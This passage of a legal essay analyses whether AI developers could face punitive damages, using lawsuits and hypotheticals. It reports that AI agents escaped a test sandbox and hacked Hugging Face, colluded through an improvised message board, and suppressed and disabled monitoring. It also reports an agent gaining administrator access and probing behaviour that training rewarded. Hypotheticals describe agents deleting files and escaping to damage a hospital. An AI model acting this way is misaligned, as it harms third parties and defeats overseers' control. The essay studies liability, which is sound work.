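In another federal case, 41 suits all concern OpenAI's alleged decision not to tell the police about a user whose account it closed in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. The following February, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The plaintiffs say two employees had recommended contacting the authorities, while OpenAI says the conversations did not meet its threshold for doing so, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). A single jury could decide who knew what and why nobody called the police. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suits and, separately, to send the dispute to British Columbia.

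Eight state attorneys general have also filed separate suits against OpenAI, with the same lawyers and many identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If the states win penalties, OpenAI can ask later juries to consider those too.

### One release decision and half a million small losses

Suppose an AI developer releases an agent even though the company's managers know it sometimes deletes files. The agent destroys records at 500,000 small businesses and costs each of them $300, or $150 million in total. Fixing the agent would have cost $5 million.

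Few owners would sue over $300. If one in a thousand did and won, compensation would total $150,000, and punitive damages at nine times that would add $1.35 million, so skipping the repair would still have saved money. In a class action, punitive damages at even a one-to-one ratio would add $150 million, or $300 per business.

This class would be much easier to try than the smokers' class. The developer's logs might show which files the agent deleted, so jurors could decide malice and set compensation by formula, then set the punitive amount in a short second phase. Setting compensation before punitive damages would avoid the mistake in *Engle*. The developer would still need a chance to raise individual defences, for example that a business had switched off its backups against instructions.

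The customers' contracts may prevent them from trying their claims together. If they agreed to arbitrate disputes individually, *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) generally lets the developer enforce that agreement. People who never used the agent have not agreed to arbitrate, but they may have no tort claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue in negligence for purely financial losses. A court could also reject negligence claims from shops that lost sales because an agent disabled a payment network.

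A mandatory class is easier to justify if the losses exceed everything the developer and its insurers can pay, because there would then be a real limited fund. But compensating the victims would use up that fund, leaving no money for punitive damages.

A government suit can avoid having to add up private losses. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, claiming that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to change those practices and take the resulting profits. In the example, that remedy could take away the $5 million the developer saved, but could not make it pay for the much larger loss it caused.

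## Could a plaintiff prove that an AI developer knowingly imposed catastrophic risk?

AI developers have warned for years that their technology could cause a catastrophe, so a plaintiff could easily prove that they knew of some danger. But to get punitive damages, she must prove that a leader of the company knew the particular conduct that hurt her was dangerous and went ahead without adequate precautions. No American jury appears to have decided that question about an AI agent.

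### What each kind of evidence proves

The table lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest, although a detailed report of an earlier accident can be stronger evidence than a trivial breach of company rules.

| Evidence | What it helps the plaintiff prove | How it can help the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements that AI could be catastrophic | Leaders took the general danger seriously | They spoke candidly, and about the whole industry |
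| A safety report or framework naming a specific danger | The company knew how a particular system could cause harm | It looked for the danger and planned for it |
| Earlier incidents | Managers knew that safeguards had failed | They investigated and made repairs |
| A rejected fix | Managers knew how to reduce the danger and chose not to | They honestly doubted that the fix would work |
| A breach of the company's own rules | Managers did less than the company itself considered safe | The rule was unclear, or stricter than safety required |
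| Concealment | Managers expected others to object | Very little, unless they had an innocent reason for silence |

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, which several nonprofit groups filed in November 2026, collects many public statements by AI leaders about catastrophic risk. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. But Altman did not yet run OpenAI, and both men were talking about the effects of AI in general over many years, so neither statement shows that its speaker thought a particular test or product was dangerous.

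The same complaint cites a document Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. This is better evidence, because it shows that Anthropic knew its victims might go unpaid. It is still weak proof of indifference, because securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and a court that treated the warning as malice would be punishing Anthropic for obeying that law.

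A developer's findings about its own systems are more useful evidence. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off the monitoring itself. If managers read that finding and kept relying on the same alerts, a later victim could use it to prove that the managers knew the alerts might fail. If they instead added a second monitor that the agents could not reach, the finding would support the defence.

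A safety framework can be used as evidence against a developer that breaks it, but only if the rule is clear. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and called the wording of its framework ambiguous. A manager who adopts one of two reasonable readings of a rule has not consciously broken it. That would change if someone had admitted in an email that the stricter reading was intended.

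Evidence of rejected fixes and concealment usually has to come from inside the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). A plaintiff would want to know who decided against that monitoring, and whether the reason was expense, delay or doubt that it would help. Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). If Florida proves that an executive suppressed a warning, other plaintiffs will have excellent evidence, much stronger than if it proves only that managers disagreed with the staff who gave the warning.

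### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. To measure their full abilities, it switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products and ran the models as agents in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents found a way onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

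*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports an investigation for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

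The harm was limited compared with what 700 cooperating agents might have done to a hospital or a power company. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently linked to such tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). That would make it hard to prove intent to injure, but a plaintiff could still try to prove conscious disregard.

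OpenAI's report describes several warnings in the weeks before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What a plaintiff could argue | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Staff knew that agents were getting around their restrictions | The team did not set policy, and leaders did not know of the message board |
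| June 27 | After an alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop | OpenAI saw a test going wrong and let it run | On-call staff misjudged the danger |
| July 5–6 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service, took it offline and tightened access | The danger was now obvious | OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found |
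| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | Someone allowed more tests two days after a serious breach | It believed that the repairs had worked |

On July 8, agents found another way onto the internet.

The decision to resume testing is the plaintiff's best evidence, because it came after a serious breach that OpenAI had investigated. She would need to find out who approved it and what that person had read. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not see at the time that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. If so, a California plaintiff could not simply combine what the internal team knew in May with what the leaders knew in July. But OpenAI does not claim that its leaders were unaware of the administrator-level breach.

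OpenAI wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This supports a claim of negligence better than one of malice, since a company can regret missing a signal that it honestly failed to understand. OpenAI's findings about training have the same weakness as evidence of malice. When it later reviewed its records, it found that the research model mainly responsible for the attack had increasingly probed its surroundings during training, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI could not have consciously disregarded a pattern it found only after the accident. It did know that AI systems often cheat on tests, having studied the problem for about a decade, but that is much more general than knowing how this model behaved in training.

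Wijk and colleagues cannot establish who knew what, because their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI investigated the attack, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI for an account of what its leaders knew, and a plaintiff would need discovery to check it.

### What California and the nonprofit groups allege

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.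 No court has ruled on these allegations.

Some of these allegations would support a punitive claim better than others. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Managers may have acted with conscious disregard if they ignored the signs, but they were at most careless if they missed them. He also blames an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety. To award punitive damages, a California jury would need evidence of what particular leaders knew, and that culture would only help explain why they might have ignored a warning.

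OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and they are not 80 confirmed attacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out. According to California, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 by the time of the suit. OpenAI might have concealed the rest, or some may have been too minor to publish. An incident also proves what managers knew in early July only if they had heard of it before then.

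Later victims will find it easier to prove that the developer knew of the danger. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours. If an agent had damaged someone's computers in those two hours, the owner could have argued that the July attack had removed any doubt about the danger.

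OpenAI answered that California seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it could help the plaintiff in a punitive damages trial, because OpenAI's leaders probably knew about a danger that every major developer has identified.

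In a broader suit, the nonprofit groups Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, and want a court to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The groups allege that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. They claim they were harmed because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond (Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

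### Why these suits do not test the punitive standards

California's unfair competition law does not provide for punitive damages. The state can win an injunction and civil penalties by proving unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices under the ordinary civil standard of proof. It need not prove malice or that a managing agent was responsible. A finding against OpenAI under that standard should not bind the company in a later punitive damages case, where the plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence.

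The amounts are also calculated differently. California is seeking up to $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total up to $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The total could be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every person misled. However the court counted, the total would depend more on the number of violations than on how much danger OpenAI's leaders knowingly accepted.

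Florida's suit comes closer to testing the punitive standards. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit includes claims for negligence, strict liability and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks damages as well as penalties. Florida filed in state court, where a plaintiff needs the judge's permission to add a punitive claim.

Nobody whose computers OpenAI's agents entered appears to have sued the company for damages. Hugging Face worked with OpenAI after the attack and did not join the suit that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, filed over it in September (Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*). The nonprofit is seeking a court order, and OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit" (ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack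 of Hugging Face*). The five private suits that Bernard and Hendrix list from mid-October concern harm from OpenAI's products and its use of children's data, not the attack.

California's suit could still help a future plaintiff. If the state obtained the messages in which OpenAI staff discussed resuming the July tests, and those messages became public at trial, a company harmed by an AI agent could use them to seek punitive damages.

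### Knowing about one dangerous user

The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a suit over ordinary use of ChatGPT, alleges more specific knowledge. She sued in San Francisco in April 2026, claiming that the chatbot fed her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him harass her. According to her complaint, as quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, an automated safety system flagged the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and closed his account, but a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake and restored it. His conversations allegedly included one titled "Violence list expansion" and named people he was stalking, including Doe.

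Doe wrote to OpenAI that November, identified the man as her stalker and asked for help. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action but did nothing. Police arrested the man in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Doe accuses OpenAI of "conscious disregard" of her safety.

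If Doe's allegations are true, OpenAI's staff knew that a particular user was dangerous, whom he was targeting and how he was using the product, and they could have closed his account. They did not need to estimate how likely AI in general was to cause harm. Altman's 2015 statement concerned a far greater danger, but it would give a jury almost no evidence of whether OpenAI knowingly endangered Doe.

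Doe's punitive claim would still have difficulties. The reviewer may have honestly misjudged the man, and was probably not a managing agent. She might do better to blame whoever decided that a reviewer could restore such an account without consulting anyone senior. Her letter is stronger evidence of knowledge, but only for the harm that followed it, and she would have to show that it reached someone who set policy. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) notes that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, over its alleged failure to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That claim depends on similarly specific knowledge.

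### An accident at a hospital network

Suppose an AI agent escapes during a developer's test and damages computers at a hospital network. The network spends $8 million replacing equipment and restoring records, but no patient is hurt. Before the test, the developer's risk team had written a memo estimating a 2 percent yearly chance of mass harm from the company's agents, and the executive who sets testing policy had read it. The network can prove negligence and causation, and in California AB 316 bars the developer from blaming the agent's autonomy in its defense.

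The outcome depends on what else the executive knew and did.

| Additional facts | California | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings only: no agent had escaped before, and the test followed company rules | Probably fails | Probably fails, but has a better chance than in California | Fails |
| Ignored escapes: agents had escaped four times in two months and damaged outside computers, and the executive changed nothing | Probably passes | Probably passes if he knew that people could be seriously hurt | Can pass if nobody disputes the records |
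| Hidden override: the executive cancelled a required human monitor and told the safety committee it was in place | Probably passes if he knew the monitor mattered | Can pass if the risk without the monitor was extreme | Can pass, but an innocent explanation could defeat it |

If there were only general warnings, the California claim probably fails because the executive did not know that harm from the test was probable. He knew of a 2 percent yearly chance of something much worse, but he used the safeguards that the company thought necessary, and few jurors would call that despicable. In Texas, the network can argue that a 2 percent chance of mass harm is an extreme risk, since jurors consider probability and magnitude together. But it must also prove that he was consciously indifferent to that risk, and the safeguards are good evidence that he was not. Colorado jurors would have to find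 beyond a reasonable doubt that he realised the test was dangerous and went ahead heedlessly, and the memo alone would not prove that.

Because of the earlier escapes, the jurors in the California case no longer have to decide whether a 2 percent chance is "probable". Four escapes in two months made another one very likely, and the executive knew that escaped agents had damaged other people's computers, which is the kind of damage done to the network.

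The escapes also make the memo more damaging. Suppose the risk team reached 2 percent by multiplying a 20 percent chance each year that an agent would attempt something catastrophic by a 10 percent chance that the test environment would fail to stop it. After four escapes, the executive could not honestly rely on the 10 percent figure. If the environment usually failed, the yearly risk was closer to 20 percent.

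In Texas, the developer would argue that damage to computers is not the serious injury required for a risk to be extreme. The network would have to show that he knew escaped agents could reach systems on which people's lives depended, and the memo would help prove this. In Colorado, the claim could succeed if the incident reports had his name on them and he admitted reading them, much as Qwest's undisputed failure to inspect its poles supported the award against it. But the jurors might have a reasonable doubt if he said an engineer had told him the environment was fixed and the engineer could not remember.

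The hidden override is the hospital network's best evidence of a guilty mind. The executive's lie to the committee shows that he expected it to stop the test if told the truth. Because he sets testing policy, he is probably a managing agent in California and a vice-principal in Texas. The developer cannot avoid punitive damages merely because he also deceived his colleagues. The lie is proof of malice, but it is not a separate ground of fraud because he told it to the committee, not the hospital network.

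But a decision isn't dangerous just because someone hid it. If the monitor only duplicated an automatic shut-off that the executive reasonably trusted, the risk may not have been extreme enough to meet Texas's standard, and Colorado jurors might doubt that he realised he was endangering anyone. If a human monitor could not have stopped the agent, the override did not cause the network's loss. The developer could then argue, under *State Farm*, that its conduct had too little connection to that loss to justify punishment.

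Even a successful claim would not make the developer pay for the catastrophic risk. If the mass harm in the memo would cost $50 billion, a 2 percent annual chance of it is an expected loss of $1 billion a year. A California award of nine times the network's $8 million compensation would be $72 million, and Colorado's ordinary cap would limit the award to $8 million.

### The developer's best defences

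The developer can argue that the accident was not the catastrophe its leaders knew about. The strength of this argument depends on how the risk team reached its estimate. If 1.9 percentage points came from criminals misusing released models and only 0.1 from escapes during tests, the executive knew of a 1-in-1,000 yearly risk from testing, and the network could not use the other 1.9 points to show how dangerous he thought the test was. The argument is much weaker if the memo dealt mainly with escapes, because the agent then harmed the network in the way the risk team had described, though it did less damage than they feared. A plaintiff should therefore demand the calculations behind the memo as well as the total.

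The developer can also argue that the risk was too remote. If it ran 500 equally risky tests a year, and all of the 2 percent came from testing, each test had about a 1-in-25,000 chance of causing mass harm. The network would reply that the executive approved a year-long programme, and that a company should not be able to make a serious risk negligible by dividing it into enough parts. The network has the better argument if one person approved all the tests. *Qwest* supports it in Colorado, because the court in that case considered thousands of uninspected poles together. The developer's position is stronger if a different manager approved each test and nobody knew the total risk.

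Precautions are usually the strongest defence, because a leader who honestly believes that a safeguard will work is not disregarding the danger. OpenAI made a similar argument in the *Raine* case, telling the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had deliberately got around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. His family disputes this account. The referrals are evidence that OpenAI had built a safeguard, but they could also help the family if someone responsible at the company saw them and realised that the safeguard was not working. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could point to its repairs of July 5 and 6. A plaintiff would answer that it had fixed particular weaknesses when the real problem was that its agents kept looking for new ones.

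The weakest defence is that competitors would have gone ahead anyway. This may explain why a developer hurried, and jurors might judge its leaders less harshly if those leaders sincerely believed that a more careless rival would otherwise win. But this developer's agent caused the hospital network's loss, and no competitor would have caused it. One developer's risk also adds to another's rather than simply replacing it. If two companies each create an independent 2 percent chance of a catastrophe, the chance that at least one occurs is nearly 4 percent.

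The developers' own conduct also undermines this defence. Altman wrote in August 2026 that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", and OpenAI later said it had paused training its most capable models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have all said they support an industrywide slowdown. A plaintiff could use these statements to argue that the companies could also have slowed down before the accident. The companies would answer that they stopped once they understood the danger, which is a good reply unless their records show that they understood it earlier.
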